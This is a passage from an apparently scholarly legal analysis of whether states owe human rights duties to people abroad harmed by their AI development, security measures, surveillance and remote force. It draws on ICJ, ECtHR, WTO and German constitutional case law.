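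The ICJ reached a similar conclusion in its July 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall. It rejected Israel's argument that the covenant did not apply in the occupied Palestinian territory, finding that the covenant covers what a state does when exercising its jurisdiction outside its own territory. The Court read the drafting history as showing that the drafters only wanted to stop people living abroad from demanding of their home state rights that their state of residence should provide. It applied the same principle in 2005, this time in a binding judgment against Uganda over its occupation of part of the Congo.

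The strict American reading is therefore probably wrong, at least by the usual methods of interpreting treaties. But López Burgos was a prisoner, and Israel and Uganda were occupying powers, so none of these decisions shows that a state owes duties to people it neither holds nor governs. Most defenders of the narrower view can accept all of them.

### How the European Court came to define control

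The European Court of Human Rights has decided far more cases on this question than any other court. Its judgments bind European states with their own AI companies, and lawyers elsewhere draw on them. The Court recognises jurisdiction outside a state's territory mainly when the state has effective control over an area, usually through its army, or when its agents have authority and control over a person.

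In April 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. Relatives of the dead and a survivor brought a case against the seventeen NATO members that were parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights declared the case inadmissible because dropping a bomb on people did not bring them within the jurisdiction of the states that dropped it. The Court rejected what it called a "cause-and-effect" notion of jurisdiction. It also rejected the idea that a state's duties could vary with its degree of control, so that a state owed a person either all the Convention's rights or none.

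The Court moved away from this all-or-nothing approach in *Al-Skeini* (2011), which concerned six Iraqi civilians who died in Basra in 2003, when Britain was an occupying power there. It found that Britain had taken over powers that normally belong to a government, above all responsibility for security, and that people killed in British security operations were within its jurisdiction. It also accepted that Convention rights could be "divided and tailored" to the situation. For example, soldiers who hold a man for an hour must not beat him, even though they cannot provide him with an education.

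*Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021), which concerned the two countries' five-day war in August 2008, took the opposite view. The Court held that during active fighting, in a "context of chaos", Russia controlled neither the area nor the people in it, so its duty under the Convention not to kill them unlawfully began only with the ceasefire. A state therefore owed civilians less while shelling their town than after occupying it. The Court made an exception for "isolated and specific acts" of violence with an element of proximity. Later in 2021, in *Carter v Russia*, it used this exception to find that Alexander Litvinenko had been within Russia's jurisdiction when Russian agents poisoned him in London.

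The Court shifted again in July 2025 with its merits judgment in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia*. It declined to treat years of planned attacks across Ukraine as mere chaos. It held that Russia, by attacking in order to take territory from Ukraine's control, had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people its attacks affected, and that they were within its jurisdiction. This is a large step away from *Banković*, because many of the victims were far from any Russian soldier. Still, the Court relied on a deliberate military campaign to seize land, which is very different from a state's poor regulation of its AI laboratories.

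### Duarte Agostinho

The climate decision of 9 April 2024 is the hardest case for anyone who thinks states owe duties to people wherever their actions have effects. Six young people in Portugal, the youngest of them eight, brought the case in September 2020, three years after wildfires killed more than a hundred people in their country. They complained against Portugal and 32 other states, arguing that those states' emissions were making heatwaves and fires worse. They later withdrew the complaint against Ukraine.

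Everyone agreed that the applicants were within Portugal's jurisdiction. The applicants conceded that no established ground brought them within the jurisdiction of the other states, and they asked the Court to develop a new one. They argued that a state should have jurisdiction if it controls a person's "Convention interests", such as life, health and home, even if it does not control the person. They pointed out that the states regulated the emissions on their territory and had known for decades what emissions do. They added that those emissions contributed materially to the danger, which Portugal could not remove alone. To keep the claim narrow, they asked only for a duty to limit emissions and suggested that the Court could confine the new ground to people living in states that are parties to the Convention.

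The governments answered that this amounted to the cause-and-effect test from *Banković*. They also argued that jurisdiction is a condition of responsibility, so the applicants could not prove jurisdiction by showing how responsible a state was for harm. And since the states together produced less than 15% of the world's emissions, even winning on every point would not have protected the applicants.

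The European Court of Human Rights accepted most of the facts on which the case for duties based on effects relies. It agreed that states have ultimate control over the activities on their territory that produce emissions, that these activities cause harm, in a complicated way, to people abroad who are "outside the remit of that State's democratic process", and that climate change is a "truly existential" problem for humankind. But in the Court's view, these facts did not justify a new ground of jurisdiction.

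The Court's main reason was that, leaving aside only its case law on intentional killing by state agents, jurisdiction outside a state's territory requires control over the person, not over the person's interests. It also reasoned that, because climate change harms people everywhere, the proposed test could bring almost anyone in the world within the jurisdiction of any party to the Convention. States could not tell in advance to whom they owed duties, and the Convention would become "a global climate-change treaty". Confining the test to Europe would be artificial, because emissions do not harm only Europeans.

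It also did not help that the danger was grave or that the states could have reduced it. The Court had already rejected an argument from capacity in 2022, in *H.F. and Others v France*, which concerned French women and children in camps in north-eastern Syria. France's ability to bring them home did not by itself make it answerable for how their Kurdish guards treated them. For the European Convention, the two decisions together reject the two more ambitious grounds in Maastricht Principle 9, foreseeable effects and decisive influence.

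The applicants also warned of a gap in protection, but the Court saw none, because each state must do its share whatever the others do, and its own residents can hold it to that. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, for example, decided the same day, the Court found that Switzerland had violated the Convention by doing too little about climate change. The Court also observed that the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion and the *Sacchi* decision used a different notion of jurisdiction, which it had not adopted. The complaint against Portugal failed too, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

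### From emissions to AI

Lawyers for the patient in State B would probably argue, much as the Portuguese applicants did, that State A had control over her interest in staying alive because it regulated the company that built the model and could have foreseen and prevented the theft. A court that followed *Duarte Agostinho* would reply that State A had no control over the patient herself.

The worry that jurisdiction would have no clear limits also applies to AI. Thieves who have copied a model can use it to attack a hospital in any country with an internet connection. If that possibility brought patients within State A's jurisdiction, patients almost everywhere would fall within it. Ordinary uses of AI would raise the same problem, since a model that millions of people abroad consult will foreseeably give some of them bad medical advice. Arguing that advanced AI might kill everyone would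 not help, because the Court accepted that climate change was existential and still refused to extend jurisdiction.

Part of the Court's reasoning about climate applies less well to AI. The Court stressed that emissions come from basic activities such as farming, heating and transport, and cannot be traced to a few dangerous installations. Training a frontier model requires a very large data centre, and a handful of companies do most of it. Investigators might also trace an attack to one stolen model, whereas nobody can trace a wildfire to one country's power stations. A court could therefore limit a new ground of jurisdiction to a few identifiable and unusually dangerous sites more easily for AI than for climate, but it would still have to abandon the rule that control must be over the person.

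The Court's answer about gaps is also weaker for AI. Portugal produces emissions, so people in Portugal can at least demand that it cut them. State B may have no frontier laboratory to regulate, and the most it can offer the patient is a better-defended hospital. State A's duties to its own residents would give her some indirect help, because securing a model against theft protects everyone the thieves might have attacked with it. But suppose State A uses the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own hospitals, then guards it carelessly. Its residents would be fairly safe and have little to complain about, while hospitals in State B would be as exposed as before.

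### Doing abroad what a state may not do at home

The main objection to the narrower view is that it lets a state do from a distance what it could not lawfully do on its own territory. The European Court of Human Rights has already endorsed the opposite principle, in language close to the *López Burgos* decision, holding that a state may not commit violations on another state's territory that it could not commit on its own. It has applied this principle mainly to people in custody and to violence at close range. Armando Rocha, writing on Verfassungsblog after the climate decision, called it an "odd result" that a state can control the source of a harm and be responsible for it under general international law, yet have no jurisdiction over the victims.

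The objection is strongest when the state does the killing. Since September 2025 the United States has attacked boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. In *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations* (2026), a submission he wrote as a UN expert, Ben Saul counts at least 151 dead and argues that the attacks violated the right to life. The administration justifies them under self-defence and the law of armed conflict, according to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026). If the American reading of article 2(1) is right, the people on those boats had no rights under the ICCPR, even though police would have violated it by shooting the same people unnecessarily on a dock in Miami.

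Defenders reply that other law still binds a state where it has no human rights jurisdiction. The UN Charter restricts the use of force, humanitarian law protects civilians in war, and a state must not let its territory be a source of serious harm to others. This is correct, and it answers the charge that State A could do as it liked. But most of these rules give claims to State B, not the patient, and State B's government may prefer not to complain if it depends on State A for its software and defence.

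Defenders can also reply that the principle concerns violations a state commits, and State A did not shut down the hospital. This reply works for the theft, but not if State A's own intelligence service shuts the hospital down. Defenders can add that states can still negotiate a treaty with a wider reach, which is a more legitimate way to change the law than a judgment. They are right about legitimacy, but a state close to AI dominance would have the least reason to sign.

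A middle position would meet most of the objection. In a 2011 book, Milanovic proposed that a state's duty to respect rights should have no territorial limit, while its duty to secure them against others should apply only where it controls territory. This keeps the persuasive part of the narrower view, since it never requires State A to police State B. It would cover a deliberate attack on the hospital but not a failure to stop thieves. Defenders of a control test can fairly object that setting interest rates and granting subsidies are also state actions, so the proposal needs a further limit, perhaps to intended or direct harm. It would also leave some AI cases unclear. If officials in State A pay for a training run and waive the security rules to save time, knowing that thieves are trying to get in, a court could reasonably describe this as either harming the patient or failing to protect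 her.

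## The view that national security comes first, and what the security exceptions permit

Some governments and strategists hold that any duties a state owes to people abroad give way when its own security is at stake. Suppose engineers in State A ask for three more months to guard a new model against theft before they finish training it. A minister refuses because the intelligence service estimates that a hostile rival is only four months behind. The minister knows a theft could endanger hospitals in State B, but thinks losing the lead would endanger everyone in State A. People who take this view usually defend it as policy, so whether any legal rule supports the minister is a separate question.

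### The case for seeking the lead

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the United States as being in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. When the White House (2025) released the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". The administration has since changed its vocabulary but not its goal. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and days later he announced a task force to keep the country in the lead, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The White House's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race for superintelligence and adds,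 "We intend to win it." Both parties in Congress support keeping the lead, according to Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026), which reports on a June hearing.

The oldest argument for this policy is that a government's first duty is to its own people. They pay for its army and can vote it out, and nobody else will defend them. If State A fell behind in AI out of concern for foreigners, and a rival's AI could disable its power grid as a result, its government would have failed its own people.

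This is a good argument for a country being able to defend itself, which takes less than AI dominance. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) sets goals of "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military AI. Defenders of dominance can answer that a country may not be able to stay only slightly ahead in AI. If the best system greatly speeds up work on its successor, a small lead grows, and a country that aims for parity ends up far behind. Nobody knows whether AI will work like this, but if it does, every serious competitor has the same reason to race.

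American officials also argue that a Chinese lead would be worse for everyone's rights. In its 2026 strategy, the White House accuses China of directing private business towards "global technological dominance", partly through state security tools. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) describes China's treatment of the Uyghurs as perhaps the most evident case of AI-assisted repression, but adds that the same technologies are prevalent in democracies. If the leading state has independent courts and a free press, people can at least expose its abuses.

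But this argument compares two possible leaders, so its strength depends on how the preferred one behaves. It cannot justify that leader in setting rights aside, because respect for rights was the reason to prefer its lead. It also gives no reason for a country to dominate its allies. Srivastava and Bullock quote a French government commission's warning that France's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty" by making it dependent on other countries. Much of that dependence is on American companies.

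A third argument is that if State A slows down and its rival does not, State A falls behind and the world gets a dangerous model anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer. This is persuasive against a pause by one country alone, but weaker against an agreed pause. Even with an agreement, though, each side would be tempted to cheat, and outsiders cannot easily tell what a data centre is training. The White House accepts in its 2026 strategy that "cooperative mutual restraint" can serve American interests in some areas. Its examples are the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and it does not mention AI in that passage. It holds that the United States should lead in AI because a leader is less likely to be surprised by someone else's breakthrough.

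China's recent statements put more weight on cooperation. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping asked the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Two days earlier, the Chinese diplomat Chen Xu, who was chairing the forum's meetings of senior officials, had reported an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). These statements do not prove restraint, because a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader, and China's own 2017 development plan aims to make it the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. A Chinese official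 could also make all three American arguments on China's behalf.

### Human rights in the American plans

In September 2025, Givens and Kornbluh complained in *AI must not ignore human rights* (2025) that neither the Action Plan nor the AI deals announced in the Persian Gulf that May mentioned human rights, and asked what it would then mean to "win". They are right about the plan, where the phrase never appears. The closest the plan comes is a promise to respect individual rights and civil liberties when building scientific datasets, some passages on free speech, and a complaint that Chinese companies are trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In its 2026 strategy, the White House promises that efforts to protect sensitive technology will protect "Americans' rights and liberties". People in other countries appear in these documents mainly as allies, customers or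 adversaries.

The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (2025) similarly objects that the push for deregulation "sidesteps serious considerations for human rights". The philosopher Mathias Risse, writing for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, says the American approach to AI and human rights has moved from advocacy to "abdication". He fears that the United States will treat countries in its orbit as "customers at best and client states at worst".

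The plan's omission of human rights does not break any law. The wording is also weak evidence either way, because a government can fill a plan with human rights and then ignore them. The omission does more to weaken the argument that an American lead would be better for rights everywhere. Givens and Kornbluh point out that Washington approved transfers of advanced chips to G42, an AI firm in the United Arab Emirates, a country known to have used spyware against journalists and dissidents. The announcements mentioned no protections against using the technology for surveillance. If an American lead were meant to protect people's rights abroad, one would expect conditions on such sales.

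### What a security clause can do

State A needs a security exception when it would otherwise break a duty, as it might by rushing a training run and leaving the model easy to steal. Building powerful AI does not by itself require an exception, since no general rule forbids it.

A security clause may suspend a duty temporarily, limit what the duty requires while keeping it in force, or exclude an activity from the treaty's scope. Under customary international law, a plea of necessity leaves the duty in place but excuses a breach of it.

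| Rule | Effect | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR, article 4 | Suspends some duties in a declared emergency | Party | Signed only, but applies in Hong Kong and Macao |
| ICESCR, article 4 | Limits rights | Signed only | Party |
| Necessity | Excuses a breach | Applies as custom | Applies as custom |
| GATT, article XXI | Removes security measures from the trade treaty's restrictions | Party | Party |
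| Council of Europe AI convention, article 3 | Removes defence and, on conditions, national security work | Signed in 2024 | Not a signatory |
| EU AI Act, article 2(3) | Removes purely military, defence and national security systems | Applies to firms selling in the EU | Applies to firms selling in the EU |

### Declared emergencies under the ICCPR

Article 4 of the ICCPR allows a government to derogate from some of the covenant's rights, meaning to suspend them formally and temporarily, in a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation". The government must officially proclaim the emergency and may depart from the covenant only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must also tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which articles it has suspended and why. The Human Rights Committee added in its non-binding General Comment 29 (2001) that even an armed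 conflict justifies suspending rights only if it threatens the life of the nation.

State A would have trouble meeting this test if its only ground was that a rival was catching up, because the rival might gain the lead and never use it. State A's choice to compete also matters. In 2007 the British judge Lord Bingham found it hard to see how a state could meet the similar test in the European Convention over a peacekeeping operation abroad that it had chosen to join and could leave. The comparison is imperfect, since leaving the AI race might not make State A any safer. Even so, State A would have to identify a current emergency rather than rely on a general fear of the future.

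Courts tend to let governments decide whether an emergency exists, but they examine the response more closely. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain suspended part of the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport. In 2004 its highest court accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against the detention scheme, because British citizens could pose the same threat and the government had not found it necessary to detain them without trial. Article 4's list of forbidden grounds of discrimination includes race, sex and religion but not nationality, so a measure aimed at foreigners does not fail automatically, though it can still fail, as the British scheme did.

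A valid derogation would let State A suspend privacy and freedom of expression to some degree, which might permit more surveillance. It could not suspend the right to life or the bans on torture and slavery, which article 4 protects in every emergency. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ confirmed that the right to life continues to apply in war, though the law of armed conflict then determines which killings are arbitrary. Competition over AI would therefore not permit State A to arbitrarily kill a person in State B who is within State A's jurisdiction.

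Declaring a national emergency under domestic law is different from derogating from the ICCPR. American presidents often declare emergencies to gain powers under domestic statutes, and the White House cites one such declaration, on energy, in the Action Plan. The United States also declared a national emergency after the September 2001 attacks, but it did not notify any derogation from the ICCPR.

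A government would probably rely on the covenant's ordinary limits first, because they require no emergency. Article 19 lets a state restrict expression by law where necessary for national security, and article 17 bans only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. Under these clauses a government can limit a right for security reasons, but it must justify each restriction.

### Limits under the ICESCR

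The ICESCR has no derogation clause. Article 4 lets a state limit the covenant's rights by law, as far as this is compatible with their nature, and "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". The article does not mention national security. The word "solely" makes it hard to apply the clause to everything a government does to outpace a rival, even if one argues that a country's welfare depends on its security.

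The ICJ applied the clause strictly in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall. Israel defended the wall as a security measure, but the Court found that the resulting restrictions on Palestinians' work, health, education and standard of living did not meet the general welfare condition. The committee that monitors the covenant went further in its non-binding General Comment 14 (2000), describing article 4 as intended mainly to protect individuals rather than to permit states to impose limits.

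Article 4 is also hard to apply to people abroad, because it refers to rights "provided by the State". China, which is a party, has no duty to limit if it owes nothing to a patient in another country. If it does owe her something, it would have to explain how taking that away promotes the general welfare, and which society's welfare counts. A government that merely spends money on AI instead of foreign aid can defend its choice more easily, because the covenant requires steps only to the maximum of a state's available resources, and defence also uses those resources.

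### The plea of necessity

The minister in State A would probably find necessity the most attractive defence, because it is not confined to one treaty. The rule appears in article 25 of the International Law Commission's (ILC) 2001 articles on state responsibility. These articles are not a treaty, but the ICJ has treated this rule as customary law.

Article 25 bars a state from pleading necessity unless its act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community as a whole. Even then, a state may not plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the duty itself rules the plea out. Necessity never excuses a breach of an overriding rule such as the ban on torture.

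The leading case concerned dams on the Danube. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build them but stopped work in 1989, arguing that they threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. In its 1997 judgment, the ICJ accepted that a state's environment can be an essential interest. It still rejected the plea, because the dangers were too uncertain and Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as purifying the water, even if they cost more. Hungary had also helped bring about the situation it complained of.

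### State A's race as a case of necessity

To apply the test to State A, suppose it owes State B a duty to take reasonable care to prevent thieves from using its models against State B's hospitals. The minister breaks that duty by refusing the three months of security work. State B protests, and State A pleads necessity.

State A could easily show an essential interest, since its survival qualifies. It could also call the peril grave if the rival's next model might defeat its defences. Imminence would be much harder to show. In the Danube case the Court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but not if a state merely fears that it might arise. A rival that is four months behind in research will not necessarily attack anyone when it catches up. The White House's 2026 strategy lists AI among technologies "where the national security implications and timelines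 remain uncertain", which would make a plea of necessity harder to support.

State A might answer that by the time the danger is certain, it will be too late to catch up. The law leaves some room for this argument. According to the ILC's commentary, a state need not be certain about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Intercepted plans for an attack with the new model might meet that standard, but a chart of the rival's benchmark scores would not.

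The "only way" condition is harder still to meet. State A could protect its power grid directly, or hire more security staff and do the work while training continues. It could also seek an agreement with the rival or ask its allies for help, because the ILC's commentary includes cooperation with other states among the available ways. An alternative defeats the plea even if it is slower or more expensive. State A would not have to trust a rival's offer of talks blindly, but it would have to show that it had seriously explored whether an agreement could work. If guarding the model would also stop the rival from stealing it, the rushed run does not serve State A's own aim. American policy reflects this connection. In June 2026, the president told security agencies both to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes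 national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

State B's interests would probably defeat the plea too. Working hospitals are an essential interest, and a stolen model could shut many of them down at once. If the model might escape human control, the whole international community has an interest at stake. A plea made to defend AI dominance itself would be even weaker, because a lead that lets State A impose its will on other states threatens their ability to govern themselves.

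Finally, State A has helped create the race. The ILC's commentary requires a substantial contribution, so merely having an AI industry would not bar a state from pleading necessity. But if State A announced that it meant to dominate and its rival sped up in response, each contributed to the danger the other now cites. A country that had joined late and reluctantly would have a stronger plea than either.

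Necessity might excuse a much smaller breach. Suppose State A learns that an AI-run attack on its water system will begin within hours, and it deploys a defensive model without first consulting State B as it had promised. State A might have no other way to stop the attack, and the risk to State B might be slight. State A might still owe compensation for any damage. The excuse would last only as long as the peril, so it could not support a ten-year policy of racing.

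It is also uncertain whether a state can use necessity to escape a human rights treaty that already has its own rules on emergencies. The ICJ raised this question in the wall opinion but left it open, because Israel had not shown that building the wall along the chosen route was the only way to protect itself. If the answer is no, State A cannot use necessity, a rule of customary law, to suspend a right that article 4 of the ICCPR protects even in an emergency.

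### The security exception in trade law

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, is more permissive. It lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances that include trade supplying a military establishment and a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". A measure that qualifies does not breach the GATT. Governments find the clause useful for measures such as bans on chip exports because they do not have to declare an emergency at home or show that they had no other option.

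States disagree over who decides whether a security exception applies. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to other countries. Russia replied that its security was a matter for Russia alone, and the United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review such a decision. The World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held instead that a panel can decide objectively whether there was a war or other emergency. The state has more freedom to define its security interests and choose its measures, but it must act in good faith, and the measures must at least plausibly protect those interests. The panel still ruled for Russia, because Russia's relations with Ukraine had plainly reached the level of an emergency.

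The panel described such an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, or heightened tension or crisis, and said that political or economic differences alone are not enough. A technological rivalry between countries that trade heavily and hold summits does not obviously qualify. In December 2022 another panel found that the tension between the United States and China over Hong Kong was not grave enough to justify American rules on labelling goods from there. An AI race accompanied by threats over Taiwan would be more likely to qualify. State A could also try to invoke the part of the clause about military supplies, which does not require an emergency.

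The United States rejects this line of rulings. When panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs the same month, the US Trade Representative responded that the WTO has no authority to second-guess a member's national security decisions. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. While the appeals are pending, the rulings are not binding.

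Even on the American reading, article XXI would not release State A from its human rights duties. The clause begins with "Nothing in this Agreement", which confines it to the GATT. If State A violated the right to health by withholding a medical system from State C, it would still have violated that right even if it won at the WTO.

### The exclusions in the two European AI texts

The newest rules on AI leave out much of the security field. On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI and human rights. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty to address the risks of AI. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, but a signature alone does not bind it to the terms.

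Article 3 contains two security exclusions. Under paragraph 2, a state need not apply the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding" that it conducts them consistently with international law, including human rights law. Paragraph 4 excludes matters of national defence without that condition. For example, an intelligence agency's translation model might fall under paragraph 2, and an army's targeting system under paragraph 4.

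The condition in paragraph 2 adds little protection for people abroad because it only preserves the human rights duties a state already has. If the ICCPR does not protect a person in State B from State A's intelligence service, the convention does not either. Paragraph 4 has no such condition, but the omission has limited effect because excluding defence from this convention does not exclude it from other treaties.

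Article 3 also excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights. State A's training run might fall outside the convention on this ground, even if it had no connection with security. A government could argue that training a model harms nobody until somebody uses it. But the exclusion would become doubtful once the developers tested the model's hacking abilities on systems outside the laboratory.

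The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies directly to companies and public bodies in the EU and to foreign companies that sell there. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. It also leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. The legislators wrote in the preamble that public international law was "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in military and defence activities, but governments dispute how far those international rules apply abroad.

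The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. If a company in State A sells one general model to European hospitals and to State A's air force, the air force's use is outside the Act, but the company must still meet the Act's requirements for the version it sells to the hospitals. A model that State A's intelligence service builds only for itself and never sells would stay outside the Act. The rules are therefore least likely to apply to the most capable secret systems.

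### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute in the United States is a small example of whose rights come up when security is at stake. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

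The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

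The surveillance assurance Anthropic sought covered only Americans. Even if the government had agreed to everything Anthropic asked, it could still have used Claude to read foreigners' messages in bulk without breaking that promise. The request on autonomous weapons, by contrast, applied regardless of nationality and would probably have protected people abroad most.

One can reasonably think that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its armed forces use AI. But people abroad, unlike American voters, cannot vote out a US government that spies on them. If companies should not set limits to protect them, those limits have to come from the law.

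## Using AI on people abroad: when surveillance and remote force bring them under the treaties

If State A reads a schoolteacher's messages in State B and then kills her with a drone, without any of its officials going near her, supporters of the control test and of the effects test would disagree about whether it owes her anything under a human rights treaty. Her claim is stronger than the hospital patient's because State A itself acts against her, with no thieves in between. But on a strict control test State A owes her nothing under the treaty, because it neither holds her nor governs the place where she lives.

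Courts and UN bodies have developed several tests for when the treaties apply abroad that require more than a foreseeable effect but less than physical control of a person or place. None of the cases behind these tests involved a model that could read a whole country's messages, so applying them to AI depends largely on how far the reasoning in those cases extends.

### Direct and foreseeable effects on life

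Under paragraph 63 of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, from autumn 2018, a state must uphold the right to life of everyone whose enjoyment of that right is under its "power or effective control". This includes people outside any territory the state controls if its "military or other activities" affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner".

Under the Committee's earlier formula, from 2004, the test was whether the person was in the state's power. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) points out that the test is now whether the state controls the person's enjoyment of the right to life. A bomber pilot controls whether the people below go on living, even though he does not control them as a jailer controls a prisoner. The victims in *Banković* would probably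 have passed this test.

The word "direct" is meant to exclude remote consequences, though the Committee does not define it. A missile strike clearly has a direct effect, while a farm subsidy that raises food prices abroad probably does not. Giving an ally the coordinates for its own strike is harder to classify. The Committee adds that international law separately forbids states from aiding or assisting others in violating the right to life.

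Article 6 of the covenant protects a person who meets the test, but killing her may still be lawful. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that lethal force in an armed conflict is generally not arbitrary if it complies with humanitarian law. Outside armed conflict, a state may kill intentionally only if this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. The Committee also says states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and how they identify targets. If an AI model identifies the targets, the disclosure should include what criteria the model uses and probably how often it is wrong. The Committee also says states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons unless their use has been shown to conform with article 6.

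Paragraph 63 covers only the right to life. In 2014 the Committee urged the United States to keep its surveillance lawful, necessary and proportionate, whatever the nationality or location of the people it watches. But the Committee has not set out a comparable test for privacy. Neither paragraph 63 nor the 2014 recommendation is binding, and the United States still denies that the covenant applies abroad.

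The inter-American system offers some support. Carrillo-Santarelli and Roa-Sánchez (2024), in *The Impact- or Causality-Based Extraterritorial Obligation to Respect Human Rights*, argue that its two main bodies have been much more consistent than their European counterpart about the duty to respect rights abroad. In 1999, for example, the Inter-American Commission found that Cuba had violated the right to life of four people when its air force shot down two small civilian planes in international airspace. Cuba did not control the airspace or, in any ordinary sense, the people. However, the Commission's findings are recommendations, and a fighter pilot who can see the plane has a more direct connection to the victims than an AI model has to a person whose messages it scores.

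### Surveillance from a state's own territory

The European Court of Human Rights protected the privacy of people abroad without changing its control test. Joshua Wieder, who lived in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, who lived in Berlin, believed that British intelligence had intercepted their messages in bulk. They complained to the British tribunal that hears such cases, but it refused to examine their complaints because both men were outside the United Kingdom.

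In *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom*, decided on 12 September 2023, the European Court found that Britain had violated the right to private life. British agencies had intercepted and searched messages in Britain, and the Court held that the interference with privacy took place there too. It rejected Britain's argument that a person's communications could not be separated from the person, so any interference took effect where the person was. PILA's *European Court of Human Rights rules that the United Kingdom's bulk interception* (2023) quotes the Court's comparison with property. If officials seize a flat in London, the interference happens in London, even if the owner lives in Florida.

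The judgment binds Britain, and other parties to the European Convention can expect the same reasoning. That reasoning applies well to AI because models run in data centres, which have a physical location. The more of the world's messages a state's companies store and process at home, the more people abroad could rely on it against that state's intelligence services. A state close to AI dominance might then owe privacy to a large part of humanity, but only if it had joined the Convention.

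For the treaties to apply, the surveillance must take place on the state's own territory, as Brick Court Chambers' *UK's secret surveillance of overseas targets within Convention jurisdiction* (2023) makes clear. If State A tapped a cable in State D and ran its model on servers there, it could argue that none of the surveillance took place on its own territory.

Hacking is also difficult to classify. If an officer in State A breaks into a phone in State B, the comparison with property seems to help State A, since the phone is in State B. If the officer copies the messages home and searches them, *Wieder* should apply because the search takes place in State A. But that reasoning may not apply if the officer only wipes the phone, or switches off a pump at a waterworks. Paragraph 63 would cover switching off the pump if people foreseeably died, but not wiping the phone.

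*Wieder* also leaves bulk surveillance lawful in principle. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights had allowed bulk interception if the law provides "end-to-end safeguards", but found the British system deficient, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception. The Court reasoned that the intrusion grows as the process moves from collecting messages, to filtering them automatically, to having an analyst read a few of them. A language model does not fit this sequence, because it can read and summarise every message at the filtering stage. If its output is a list of names, a court should treat the machine's reading as a serious intrusion, even if no human has read the messages yet.

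### The German court on foreign intelligence

Germany's highest court had already gone further in 2020. The complainants were mostly journalists who reported on human rights violations in conflict zones and authoritarian states. They challenged a 2016 statute that let the Federal Intelligence Service search the communications of foreigners abroad without suspecting them of anything. The service had to filter out the communications of Germans and of people in Germany.

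The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) held that the constitution's fundamental rights bind German authorities wherever they act. At least the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press protect foreigners in other countries against interference by the German state. This protection applies whether Germany's foreign intelligence service intercepts their messages from Germany or from abroad, so the service could not avoid it by moving its servers.

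The Court relied on a clause that binds every branch of the state to fundamental rights and mentions no territorial limit. It also noted that the drafters were responding to Nazi tyranny in 1949. It reasoned that binding German officials to German rights does not infringe other countries' sovereignty, because it restricts only what Germany itself may do.

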